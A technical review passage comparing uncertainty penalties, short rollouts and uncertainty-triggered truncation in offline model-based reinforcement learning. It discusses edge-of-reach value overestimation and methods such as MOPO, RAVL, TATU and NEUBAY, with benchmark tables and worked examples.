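These results are compatible with the long rollouts that Lu and colleagues favoured, because their agent learned a policy from penalised rollouts before it acted, whereas the agent in *HaM-World* searches for the best action sequence in an unpenalised model. The 200-step rollouts that disappointed Janner and colleagues had no penalty either. Together, the results suggest that a penalty allows longer rollouts, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would vary the length at several fixed penalty weights. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty at a fixed length, Janner and colleagues varied the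 length without a penalty, and the search varied both at once.

### Choosing settings without the real environment

Most of these experiments tested values of λ and the rollout length in the environment, which an offline agent can't do before it is deployed. For nearly every D4RL dataset, Yu and colleagues tried the four combinations of one or five steps with a λ of 1 or 5 and reported the best final performance. On two datasets they used values outside that grid because those worked better. The Bayesian search needed a score for every setting it tried and took about 200 hours on one GPU for each dataset. Lu and colleagues hope for methods that can evaluate an agent accurately without querying the environment.

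Their own results show roughly what this access is worth:

| Settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, tuned for each dataset on a small grid | 34.2 |
| One setting for all datasets | 49.0 |
| The better of two settings on each dataset | 57.8 |
| Bayesian search on each dataset | 65.2 |

The second setting used 10-step rollouts and a target of 0.5. Picking the better of the two settings on each dataset added 8.8 points. Some of that may be luck, since the higher of two noisy scores is above average even when the settings are equally good. The full search gained 31 points over MOPO, and the single setting achieved just under half of that gain. A designer with one fixed dataset and no simulator should expect results closer to the second row than the fourth.

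Penalties and short rollouts are also hard to compare because both need tuning, and a tuned penalty will look better than an untuned horizon whatever their merits. A penalty has more settings to tune, including the choice of uncertainty estimate, the penalty weight and the number of models, so it gains more from tuning in the real environment and may lose more when that isn't possible.

Comparisons between published methods are even harder to interpret, because the code often differs from the paper. In MOReL's code, Lu and colleagues found that the penalty for stopping differed from the published value, the reward function appeared to be written by hand instead of learned, and the rollouts had a minimum length that the paper doesn't mention. They say it is unclear whether MOReL beat MOPO because of its form of pessimism or in spite of it, since it also used a different policy learner. So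 we can't tell from the two methods' scores whether it is better to penalise uncertain steps or stop at them.

### Tasks with few delayed harms

The benchmark tasks are also a poor test of whether a method accounts for distant consequences. The D4RL locomotion tasks mainly reward forward speed at each step, and the harm from a bad movement, such as a fall, usually follows quickly. They contain nothing like the Delayed harm plan. An agent with five-step rollouts therefore misses little, and the scores don't reflect a penalty's advantage of leaving later losses at full weight.

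All of these experiments also bootstrapped after the last simulated step, and none lowered the discount factor. Their results on short rollouts therefore show the effect of limiting how much the agent uses the model. They don't show what happens when a planner ignores later reward or gives it less weight.

The tests on a simulated hand come a little closer, because the reward is rare. Lu and colleagues compared their tuned version of MOPO with CQL, a method that learns conservative value estimates without a model. On data from an expert turning a pen, tuning raised MOPO's score from 15.1 to 50.6, but CQL scored 107.0. CQL also did better on four of the other five hand datasets. Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned model failed to capture the rare rewards, and neither a penalty nor a different rollout length would necessarily fix that error. They say that the best settings on these tasks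 mirrored those for locomotion. However, the six combinations they list match six from the locomotion table to the second decimal place, which suggests that they reused the settings or copied them by mistake. Either way, the list adds no independent evidence for long rollouts.

Yu and colleagues also tried MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent chooses doses of two drugs and the infection responds over time. MOPO earned 13,485, with a standard deviation of 3,901 over three runs. A method without a model earned 11,709, the best episode in the data earned 15,986, and an agent that could experiment on the simulated patient earned 25,716. Of the tasks in these experiments, this one comes closest to testing early choices that have late effects, but Yu and colleagues didn't report how the result changed with the penalty or the rollout length.

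## Experiments that replace the learned model with the true one

The experiments described so far changed how the agent guarded against the learned model's errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the errors by generating rollouts with the true dynamics. They otherwise kept the usual offline procedure, in which soft actor-critic trains on short rollouts from recorded states.

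Without model error, every ensemble-based penalty is zero, which is a perfect uncertainty estimate. By the theorem of Yu and colleagues, the learned policy should then be optimal, but most of the agents did far worse than agents trained in a flawed model.

The table gives normalised scores averaged over six runs. MOBILE (Sun and colleagues, 2023) penalises disagreement among the models about the learner's value target. With the true dynamics, its penalty and MOPO's are both zero, so the two methods share a column. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

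| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
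| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Five of the nine scores fell below 20. The Hopper medium-replay score fell by about a third, with a standard deviation of 32.2 between runs. HalfCheetah scores mostly did not collapse, so the paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that environment. The paper does not explain this exception. Rollout length may be relevant, since RAVL used five-step rollouts on the HalfCheetah datasets and one-step rollouts on the other six. The HalfCheetah medium entry may also be a copying error, because the paper reports a 7 per cent fall there, which would make the score about 69.

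Another weakness of the comparison is that its two penalty columns may come from different code. MOBILE's learned-model scores are identical to those that Ni and colleagues list, so both groups probably took them from the MOBILE paper. A second experiment addresses this weakness by blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions and training MOPO on each blend. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though Sims and colleagues tuned λ over values from 1 to 200.

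### How an error at the last step spreads

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to what they call edge-of-reach states. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can bring the agent there on the last step of a k-step rollout, but no policy can bring it there sooner. (Their formal definition rules out only steps 1 to k−1. It should also rule out the starting states, because the learner updates those.)

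Edge-of-reach states matter because of bootstrapping. Each simulated step updates the value estimate for its starting state, using a target that includes the estimate for the next state. An edge-of-reach state appears only as a next state, so the learner uses its value estimate in targets but never updates it.

A small corridor shows the consequence. The agent can stay where it is or move right, but it can't go back. Staying at position 0 earns 1 per step and everything else earns nothing, so with γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10. The dataset contains only position 0, the model is perfect, and rollouts last two steps, so position 2 is edge-of-reach. Suppose the untrained value function assigns position 2 a value of 20, when its true value is 0.

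1. The step from position 1 to position 2 sets the value of moving right from position 1 to 0.9 × 20 = 18.
2. The step from position 0 to position 1 sets the value of moving right from position 0 to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.
3. Staying at position 0 now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.2 = 15.6.
4. The agent therefore moves right and earns nothing.

More rollouts wouldn't help, because no two-step rollout includes an action taken at position 2. An underestimate would do no harm. If the initial estimate were −20, the agent would stay at position 0 and earn the full 10. As with model exploitation, the agent acts on overestimates because it picks the highest estimate.

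So far this explains a wrong choice, but estimates that grow without limit also require a feedback loop. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so raising the value of position 1 also changes the value of position 2. Ni and colleagues point out that the values of edge-of-reach states can drift in this way even though the learner never updates them directly. Suppose that each rise of 1 at position 1 raises position 2 by 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rise of 1 at position 2 raises position 1 by 0.9, which raises position 2 by a further 1.08. After 100 rounds, the rise of 1 has grown to about 2,200. With a discount factor of 0.8, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the rises would die out. Ni and colleagues suggest lowering the discount factor when value estimates start to inflate.

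Sims and colleagues also prove that an error of ε in the value of the last state can add at most γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the error at step t. The proof works backwards along the rollout. The error in each estimate is at most the learner's error in fitting its target plus γ times the error in the next estimate, and applying this k − t times gives the result. In the corridor, the error of 20 becomes 18 one step back and 16.2 two steps back. The result is only an upper limit and applies equally to errors that are too high and too low, as Ni and colleagues note when they extend it to agents that remember their history, so it doesn't establish that values will be overestimated. The argument for overestimation depends on the maximisation.

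An agent acting in the real environment would reach position 2, find nothing there and lower its estimate. Unlike an offline agent, whose rollouts always start from the same pool of states, Janner and colleagues' MBPO agent also kept adding the states it visited to its pool, which may be why one-step rollouts worked so well for it.

### A test where the correct values are known

To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built an environment simple enough that they could compute correct values. A point moves on a plane, and each action is a displacement added to its position. Rollouts use the exact dynamics, start inside a square from −2 to 2 on each axis, and last k = 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The edge-of-reach states form a band around the area that the point can reach in nine steps or fewer.

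Returns rose for about 25 epochs. From then until about epoch 160, the policy increasingly targeted states and actions missing from its rollouts. Once it began to reach edge-of-reach states, the value estimates grew without limit and returns collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point in the outer band, regardless of the reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but substituted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of 0.4 per cent of the states in training, and the agent learned the task. Because nothing else was changed, this is good evidence that these states caused the failure in this environment. It isn't a practical method, since a designer who knew the correct values wouldn't need to learn them.

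### Whether model exploitation could explain the inflated values

The usual explanation for inflated values on the benchmark is model exploitation. Sims and colleagues tested this by running the procedure with a learned model and no penalty. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, the value estimates exceeded 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a constant reward is 100 times the reward, so estimates that high would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step.

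The rewards the agent sampled were below 10. They averaged 3.96 per step on this dataset, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah medium they averaged 4.89, against 5.01 under the true dynamics, and on Hopper medium-replay 2.37 against 2.44. A reward of 3.96 on every step forever has a discounted value of about 400, so the value estimates were about 25 million times too high for the rewards the agent received.

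This evidence rules out false rewards as the cause of the explosion, but it doesn't show that the model's errors were harmless. A model that fails to predict falls would give the agent ordinary rewards for steps that would never take place. The model of the walking robot, for example, overstated the return by 49.7 with a reward of only 1 per step. Comparing rewards per step can't detect this exploitation. But this exploitation could only inflate values to a few hundred on these tasks, so something else must account for the rest.

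### Using pessimistic values instead of pessimistic dynamics

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) removes the penalty on model uncertainty and trains several value networks instead of the usual two. Every network learns from the same target:

r + γ × the lowest of the networks' estimates for the next state

The value networks' estimates, like the predictions of an ensemble of models, differ most at states the networks haven't trained on, so the lowest estimate is especially low at edge-of-reach states. If ten networks' estimates for position 2 in the corridor range from −15 to 20, the target uses −15, and the agent stays at position 0. In the plane environment, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than at others, and RAVL did about as well as the version with corrected values.

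RAVL's technique of taking the minimum over several value networks comes from EDAC, a model-free method that An and colleagues published in 2021. RAVL also borrows a term, weighted by η, that keeps the networks different from one another. In EDAC, the minimum discourages any action unlike the recorded ones. RAVL's rollouts contain the current policy's own actions, so the minimum mainly discourages states that the rollouts don't cover, and the agent can move further from the recorded behaviour.

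RAVL averaged 96.0 with the true dynamics and 93.8 with a learned model. Across all 12 locomotion datasets, RAVL with a learned model averaged 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which doesn't use a model. Using a model therefore added little to EDAC's average. The clearest gains were on HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, at about 13 points each.

The claim that RAVL won't fail as models improve needs qualifying, because Sims and colleagues retuned η for the true dynamics. On Walker2d medium-expert, they raised it from 1 with the learned model to 200 with the true one. Someone working offline with an improved model would have no environment in which to discover that η needed to change. The penalty methods couldn't be retuned in a comparable way, since λ has no effect when u is zero. Sims and colleagues call RAVL stable across settings of η, but on HalfCheetah medium-replay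 its score ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 across the three settings they report.

The RAVL experiments also included a benchmark in which the agent sees camera images. RAVL averaged 37.6 with a standard deviation of 7.0, while the method it builds on averaged 35.5 with a standard deviation of 12.0. The gain is small relative to the variation. These tests kept the penalty on model uncertainty because a weight of 10 gave better results than a weight of 0, so pessimistic values didn't make the penalty redundant there.

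### What the penalties had been preventing

If edge-of-reach states cause most of the trouble on D4RL, the success of uncertainty penalties needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties suppressed the value errors by accident. Model uncertainty and the chance that a state is edge-of-reach both tend to grow with distance from the recorded data, so a penalty on uncertain steps lowers the targets in many of the places where the value function is least reliable.

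The RAVL paper measured the overlap by comparing MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These figures support the explanation only moderately, since even at the highest correlation one quantity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The collapse at zero penalty is stronger evidence, because it shows that the agents needed protection from something other than model error.

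Yu and colleagues attributed the benefit of MOPO's penalty to its control of model exploitation. But removing the penalty also removes its effect on the value function, so comparing MOPO with and without it can't separate the two effects. The same applies to their penalty based on true model error, which is zero under the true dynamics and would have left the agent just as exposed.

Fixed truncation with bootstrapping can also make the agent overconfident, through the value function instead of the model, because the value estimate that replaces the later steps may be badly wrong at the states where rollouts stop. In the four-plan example, a false estimate of 100 at the cut was enough to make the agent choose the Model error plan, and the corridor shows that such an estimate can arise even when the model is perfect. A planner that ignores all reward after its last step has no value estimate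 to inflate, but in the four-plan example it chose the Delayed harm plan.

### Later evidence and the limits of the result

No other group appears to have published a rerun of the true-dynamics test. The closest support comes from Ni and colleagues, who trained agents without a penalty in learned models and found that shorter rollouts often led to inflated values and near-zero scores. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* describes the same trade-off between bootstrapping errors and model errors, but to motivate its method, not to test the edge-of-reach explanation.

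*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a similar failure in control from images. A policy trained offline without an uncertainty penalty produced no meaningful behaviour, which the paper attributes mainly to value overestimation. Adding the penalty didn't make the policy safe enough, especially in the harder version of the task.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports the opposite cause of failure for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Policies trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 or less earned high rewards in the learned model but failed badly under the real dynamics, while a weight of 1.0 gave good results. Model exploitation predicts such misleading rewards, which Sims and colleagues did not find on D4RL. The two results are compatible if the robot's model was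 less accurate over the rollouts used. Sims and colleagues say that models of the main benchmark tasks are highly accurate, so value errors dominate there, and that other tasks may involve both problems.

Their result also covers fewer methods than their wording suggests. They correctly include MOReL among the methods whose penalties vanish with the true dynamics, but Ni and colleagues note that it uses rollouts of up to 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a value estimate after 500 steps has a weight of less than 1 per cent, so a wrong estimate there would do much less damage than one after five steps. COMBO, another offline method, doesn't penalise model uncertainty. It lowers the value estimates of simulated states and actions that the data don't support, and raises those of recorded ones. This protection wouldn't vanish with a perfect model, and the true-dynamics experiment didn't test it.

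Recent work also suggests that penalties still help guard against model error when value errors matter less. ADM-v2, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues report that its long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty, and that very long rollouts could hurt performance when the penalty was light. Bootstrapping contributes little to the value estimates over rollouts of that length, so error in the learned model is the likely cause.

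## Experiments that cut rollouts where the model is uncertain

The results of Sims and colleagues make it hard to choose a rollout length, because short rollouts rely on value estimates that may be badly wrong and long ones rely more on a flawed model. Uncertainty-triggered truncation avoids choosing one length for every rollout by using the uncertainty estimate to set each rollout's length rather than to lower its reward.

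### Three early methods and their thresholds

Researchers first used uncertainty cutoffs to keep rollouts short. Pan and colleagues introduced M2AC in 2020 for agents that keep collecting data. At each simulated step, M2AC ranks rollouts by uncertainty and stops the most uncertain quarter, with a limit of 10 steps. It also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. If a quarter of the remaining rollouts stop at every step, only about 6 per cent complete all 10. Because the ranking only compares rollouts with each other, M2AC discards a quarter of the predictions however accurate the model is overall.

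Zhang, Lyu and colleagues brought truncation to fixed datasets in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method, TATU, adds up the uncertainty along a rollout and stops the rollout when the total passes a threshold, usually half the highest uncertainty of any step in the dataset. A rollout can therefore stop even if no single step is very uncertain. If every step has a tenth of that highest uncertainty, the rollout stops at the sixth step.

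MOPO with TATU kept MOPO's penalty and limited rollouts to five steps. It averaged 71.3 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, up from 49.4 for MOPO alone. However, Ni and colleagues list a tuned version of MOPO at 70.3, so much of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, though the tuned version trained for three times as many steps.

Zhang and colleagues varied the step limit and the uncertainty threshold separately on the Hopper medium-replay data, and cutting rollouts too early lowered the score more than cutting them too late. A limit of one step gave a score of 26.7, while every limit they tried from three to ten steps gave between 100 and 104. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of the highest recorded uncertainty reduced the score to 52.8, with a standard deviation of 31.7 across runs.

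Their theoretical bound is less convincing. Under it, a policy's return in the truncated model exceeds its true return by at most the threshold times a constant, which is about the size of the largest reward when the penalties are small. Suppose the walking robot has a 1 per cent chance of falling on its first step only, and the model misses it. The accumulated error is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.01 never stops the rollout. At γ = 0.99 the return is 100 in the model and 99.0 in reality, a gap about 100 times as large as the bound allows. One early mistake can eliminate all later reward, so the bound needs another factor of roughly the effective horizon.

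Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replaced M2AC's ranking with a threshold on the ensemble's disagreement that adjusts during training. To set the threshold, their method, MACURA, takes the 95th percentile of disagreement across rollouts after the first simulated step, averages this figure over training so far, and multiplies it by a scaling factor that the designer tunes. Each rollout stops when disagreement reaches the threshold or after 10 steps. MACURA has no reward penalty, because a penalty can discourage an agent from visiting places where new data would improve its model.

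On most of the simulated robots that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested, MACURA learned faster than M2AC and than MBPO, whose rollout lengths follow a fixed schedule. MACURA performed substantially worse on a simulated humanoid when it used M2AC's ranking. Learning became unstable when the scaling factor was high, as expected from model exploitation, but also when it was low, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the strict threshold set by a low factor leaves such a narrow set of simulated steps that the value function overfits. Greater dependence on bootstrapping could also contribute, although Janner and colleagues' online agent learned well from one-step rollouts.

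### What the agent learns at the cut

After cutting a rollout, the agent still needs a value for the action that caused the cut. Suppose a robot can take a familiar action worth 100 in total at γ = 0.99. A less familiar action gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 80, so its true value is 80.2, but taking it would push the uncertainty past the threshold. The table shows the value the agent assigns to the less familiar action under three treatments. In one column, the value function overestimates both that action and the next state at 150 each, and in the other it underestimates both at 50.

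| Treatment of the cut | Estimates too high (150) | Estimates too low (50) |
|---|---|---|
| End the task with the worst outcome | −98 | −98 |
| Keep the step and bootstrap | 149.5 | 50.5 |
| Discard the step and make no update | 150 | 50 |

Ending the rollout with a bad outcome, as MOReL does with its HALT state, makes the agent avoid the action whatever the value function predicts. This gives the most protection but also rules out good unfamiliar actions. With the other two treatments, the agent takes the wrong action if the estimates are too high.

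Bootstrapping and discarding differ when the next state is familiar. After one of the error spikes that Lu and colleagues described, an agent that bootstraps can use its well-trained value estimate for the familiar next state, though the model may have predicted the wrong state. An agent that discards the step learns nothing about the action, but it still uses its estimate of that action's value to update the previous step. The untrained estimate can therefore spread backwards, as it does from edge-of-reach states.

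MACURA discards the step that crosses the threshold, which is less dangerous than it would be offline because the agent keeps collecting data. TATU's definition adds an extra penalty to that step, which would make the cut a bad outcome for the agent. But its published pseudocode discards the step before the agent trains on it, so an implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would never apply the extra penalty.

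Ni and colleagues chose bootstrapping, and their method, NEUBAY, allows rollouts as long as the task. They needed another way to stop inflated estimates from misleading the agent.

### What a penalty gives up

NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty because it aims to maximise average return over the models in the ensemble rather than worst-case return. It treats each model as a world the agent might be in. A recurrent neural network summarises everything the agent has seen in the current episode, so the agent can work out which world it is in and adapt.

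In the slot-machine example, an agent with a large penalty stays with the familiar arm, which pays out half the time, and wins about 50 of the 100 pulls in an episode. With memory and no penalty, the agent of Ni and colleagues learned to try the unseen arm for a while and then commit to the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the unseen arm paid out less than half the time, and much better when that arm paid out more than half the time.

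Suppose the agent tries the unseen arm 10 times and then correctly identifies the better arm. If the unseen arm pays 90 per cent of the time, the agent collects 90, a gain of 40. If it pays 10 per cent of the time, the agent collects 46, a loss of only 4, because it goes back to the familiar arm.

This reasoning assumes that a bad choice wastes only the pulls spent on it. If those two possibilities are equally likely, trying the unseen arm gains 18 on average. Adding a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 would lower that average gain by 10, so an agent that maximises its average return would still try the arm, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

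### Why longer rollouts hold down value estimates

NEUBAY updates its value estimates one simulated step at a time. Over a rollout of H steps, these updates add up to the H simulated rewards plus the value estimate at the cut, weighted by γᴴ. Suppose the value estimate at the cut is 1,000 when the true value is 100, and the model overstates every reward by 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the errors at the start of the rollout are as follows.

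| Rollout length | Error from the value estimate | Error from the model's rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 856 | 0.5 | 856 |
| 64 | 473 | 4.7 | 478 |
| 256 | 69 | 9.2 | 78 |
| 512 | 5 | 9.9 | 15 |

Long rollouts work well in the example because the model's error per step stays small and constant. If the error grew quickly with rollout length, the best rollout would be shorter. The uncertainty threshold is meant to stop a rollout before that happens.

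Rollout length also affects the feedback loop that makes value estimates explode. Suppose again that each rise of 1 in the estimate at the start of a rollout raises the estimate at the cut by 1.2. With 5-step rollouts, 95 per cent of that 1.2 carries back to the start, so an initial rise of 1 becomes 1.14 after one round and more than 500,000 after 100. With 64-step rollouts, only 53 per cent carries back, so the rise shrinks to 0.63 after one round and soon dies out. In this example, the rise shrinks with each round once rollouts are at least 19 steps long.

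### How NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable

Longer rollouts only help if the model stays reasonably accurate, so Ni and colleagues changed several parts of the usual procedure.

MOPO and MBPO switch networks from step to step, but NEUBAY keeps the same one until the rollout ends. If the model changed at every step, the agent could learn little from its early observations about the world it would face later, so its memory would be of little use. Keeping one network gives up the protection that switching provides against errors in any one network. An agent with memory could in principle recognise a particular model from its predictions and exploit that model's mistakes.

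A larger ensemble covers more of the environments that might fit the data. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 20 lowered the average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the score to 65.9.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed overall size. NEUBAY's models predict the change in the state from one step to the next, so normalising the signals just before the output limits how large that change can be. If each predicted change is at most 0.5, for example, a 100-step rollout can't end more than 50 away from where it began. Without a limit, an error that grew by 10 per cent a step would be nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. The limit keeps predictions from reaching impossible values, though they can still be inaccurate. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, predictions from models without layer normalisation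 diverged after about 10 steps.

Ni and colleagues measure uncertainty as the spread between the models' average predictions and calculate it for every recorded step. They stop a rollout when its uncertainty exceeds the ζ quantile of those values. At ζ = 0.9, a rollout stops at any step more uncertain than 90 per cent of the recorded ones. At ζ = 1.0, their default, it stops only at a step more uncertain than every recorded one. The threshold adapts to the scale of uncertainty in each dataset, so the cuts stay the same if the ensemble understates its uncertainty by the same factor everywhere. But rollouts will run too far if the ensemble understates its uncertainty only on unfamiliar steps.

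Rollouts start from recorded steps, as in MBPO, so the agent can reach the later parts of a task without simulating everything before them. The agent's memory begins with the real history up to the starting step.

### The penalty and the threshold compared

Ni and colleagues then varied the penalty and the threshold separately. They divided the uncertainty of each step by its average over the dataset, so λ = 1 subtracts 1 from the reward of a step with average uncertainty. The table shows average normalised scores on four groups of tasks. NeoRL is a benchmark with the same simulated bodies as D4RL, but its data come from more predictable policies and cover a narrower range of states and actions. The hand tasks use D4RL's simulated hand.

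| Setting | D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Hand (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: λ = 0, ζ = 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| λ = 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
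| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference and a large one lowered performance. Rewards on these tasks are typically a few points per step, so λ = 0.2 subtracts only a small part of the reward on an average step, while λ = 5 can subtract more than the whole reward.

Lowering the threshold hurt performance far more. If simulated steps were as familiar as the recorded ones and independent of each other, a rollout would last 10 steps on average at ζ = 0.9 and 1,000 at ζ = 0.999. Ni and colleagues report that ζ = 0.9 corresponds roughly to a limit of 1 to 10 steps. The score was 5 or less on 16 datasets at ζ = 0.9, on 6 at ζ = 0.99, and on none at ζ = 0.999. In the failed runs, the agent's value estimates were far higher than the returns it earned. At ζ = 1.0, the 75th-percentile rollout length was 64 to 512 steps on 21 of the 23 tasks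 that last 1,000 steps.

Lowering the threshold exposes the agent to less model error, but without a penalty it also makes the agent more overconfident, because the agent relies more on value estimates that nothing corrects.

These results don't show that long rollouts are better than a penalty in general. Ni and colleagues used scores from the true environment to tune the share of real data in training and the learning rate of the agent's memory for the default on each dataset. They kept both fixed during the sweeps, which favours the default. The averages for the hand and AntMaze also leave out tasks on which the default scored about zero. Most importantly, the sweeps never combined a low threshold with a penalty. TATU did well on Hopper with very short rollouts and a penalty, so a penalty might have prevented many of the failures.

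NEUBAY also has other protections against inflated values. On most datasets, at least half of its training data was real, compared with the 5 per cent that earlier methods often used. The agent also learns from ten value networks. Ni and colleagues don't count general techniques from online learning as conservatism, but these techniques can also lower value estimates.

The sweeps also cast doubt on how much of NEUBAY's locomotion performance comes from adapting to the environment. Removing the agent's memory changed its average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory mattered much more on AntMaze, where removing it lowered the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

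### Where a penalty helps and where it hurts

The penalty's effect varied widely between datasets. On the Hopper medium data, the score without a penalty was 54.2, and the best penalty raised it to 105.8. On Hopper random, the score rose from 24.5 to 48.2, though the scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 28.5 between runs. On a hand task that uses human demonstrations of turning a pen, it rose from 20.8 to 35.9. The best λ was different for each of these three datasets.

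Using the best penalty on the two Hopper datasets and none on the other ten would raise the D4RL locomotion average to about 86.4, higher than every method in the comparison. However, this gain would depend on choosing the penalty by testing in the real environment. The best results may therefore come from long rollouts that stop when the model is uncertain, combined with a penalty on some datasets.

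The Hopper medium data come from one policy, so they cover few kinds of behaviour. Ni and colleagues found that this kind of dataset suits NEUBAY least. Its scores were statistically among the best on 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, compared with 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage and 5 of 11 low-quality datasets. Heavy penalties lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets and barely affected the medium-expert ones. This agrees with the slot-machine example, since a penalty does the most harm when the recorded behaviour is poor and the better options lie outside it.

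In AntMaze, where reward is rare, even a penalty weight of λ = 0.04 reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. This may be partly because the penalty is too large relative to the reward. If reaching the goal earns 1 and takes 200 steps, that reward is worth 0.13 at the start with γ = 0.99, while penalties along a route of average uncertainty add up to about 3.5. An agent that stayed forever in a place with half the average uncertainty would accumulate a penalty of only 2, so it would have no incentive to head for the goal. This doesn't explain why the score recovered to 12.0 at λ = 5. Ni and colleagues point to sparse rewards, narrow data, and contact between the robot and the maze, which makes the dynamics hard to model.

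Methods with explicit conservatism still lead on average in all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Hand, all 6 tasks | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, all 6 tasks | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

These competing methods are conservative in different ways. VIPO trains its model to agree with value estimates learned from the data. MoMo has its own way of measuring uncertainty. LEQ deliberately lowers its value estimates instead of penalizing model uncertainty, so its large lead on AntMaze is not evidence for an uncertainty penalty. Most of the competing methods' scores also come from their own papers, which used training runs of different lengths.

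NEUBAY set a new best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on 3. An agent with no uncertainty penalty can therefore match strong conservative methods on many datasets, but it still needs an uncertainty estimate to determine where to stop its rollouts.

### A robot study that cuts the model's training rollouts

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026) applies the same idea earlier, while a model of the ANYmal D robot is being trained. To make such a model accurate over many steps, engineers have it predict 32 steps in a row from its own predictions and train it on the error at each step. Early in training, the later predictions are too inaccurate to teach the model much, and computing them takes time.

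The study's method stops each batch of predictions when five output networks disagree more than they did when predicting two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up period. It always keeps at least four steps. The table compares this method with three fixed prediction lengths, with results averaged over three runs. Errors are in standard deviations of the data.

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps used |
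|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Earlier published method, rebuilt | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Cut where uncertain | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Steps for the 8-step and adaptive methods are counted only until they match the accuracy of the 32-step method. By this count, the adaptive method saved 72 per cent of the simulated steps. It also had the lowest error over 160 steps, about 9 per cent below the 32-step method. The 8-step method was the most accurate over 32 steps, but its accuracy fell faster beyond that.

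The researchers recorded the rollout lengths from the adaptive runs and trained new models on the same schedule without using uncertainty estimates. At every prediction distance, the new models' errors matched those of the adaptive models to within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from moving gradually from short predictions to long ones, and the uncertainty estimate helped by finding a good schedule without manual tuning.

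The researchers trained controllers in the more accurate model and in a fixed-length model, with several penalty weights, and saw no clear difference in how good the controllers were. With both models, a larger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward. Uncertainty affected the controller's training only through the penalty, so the experiment doesn't test truncation as a safeguard for the controller.

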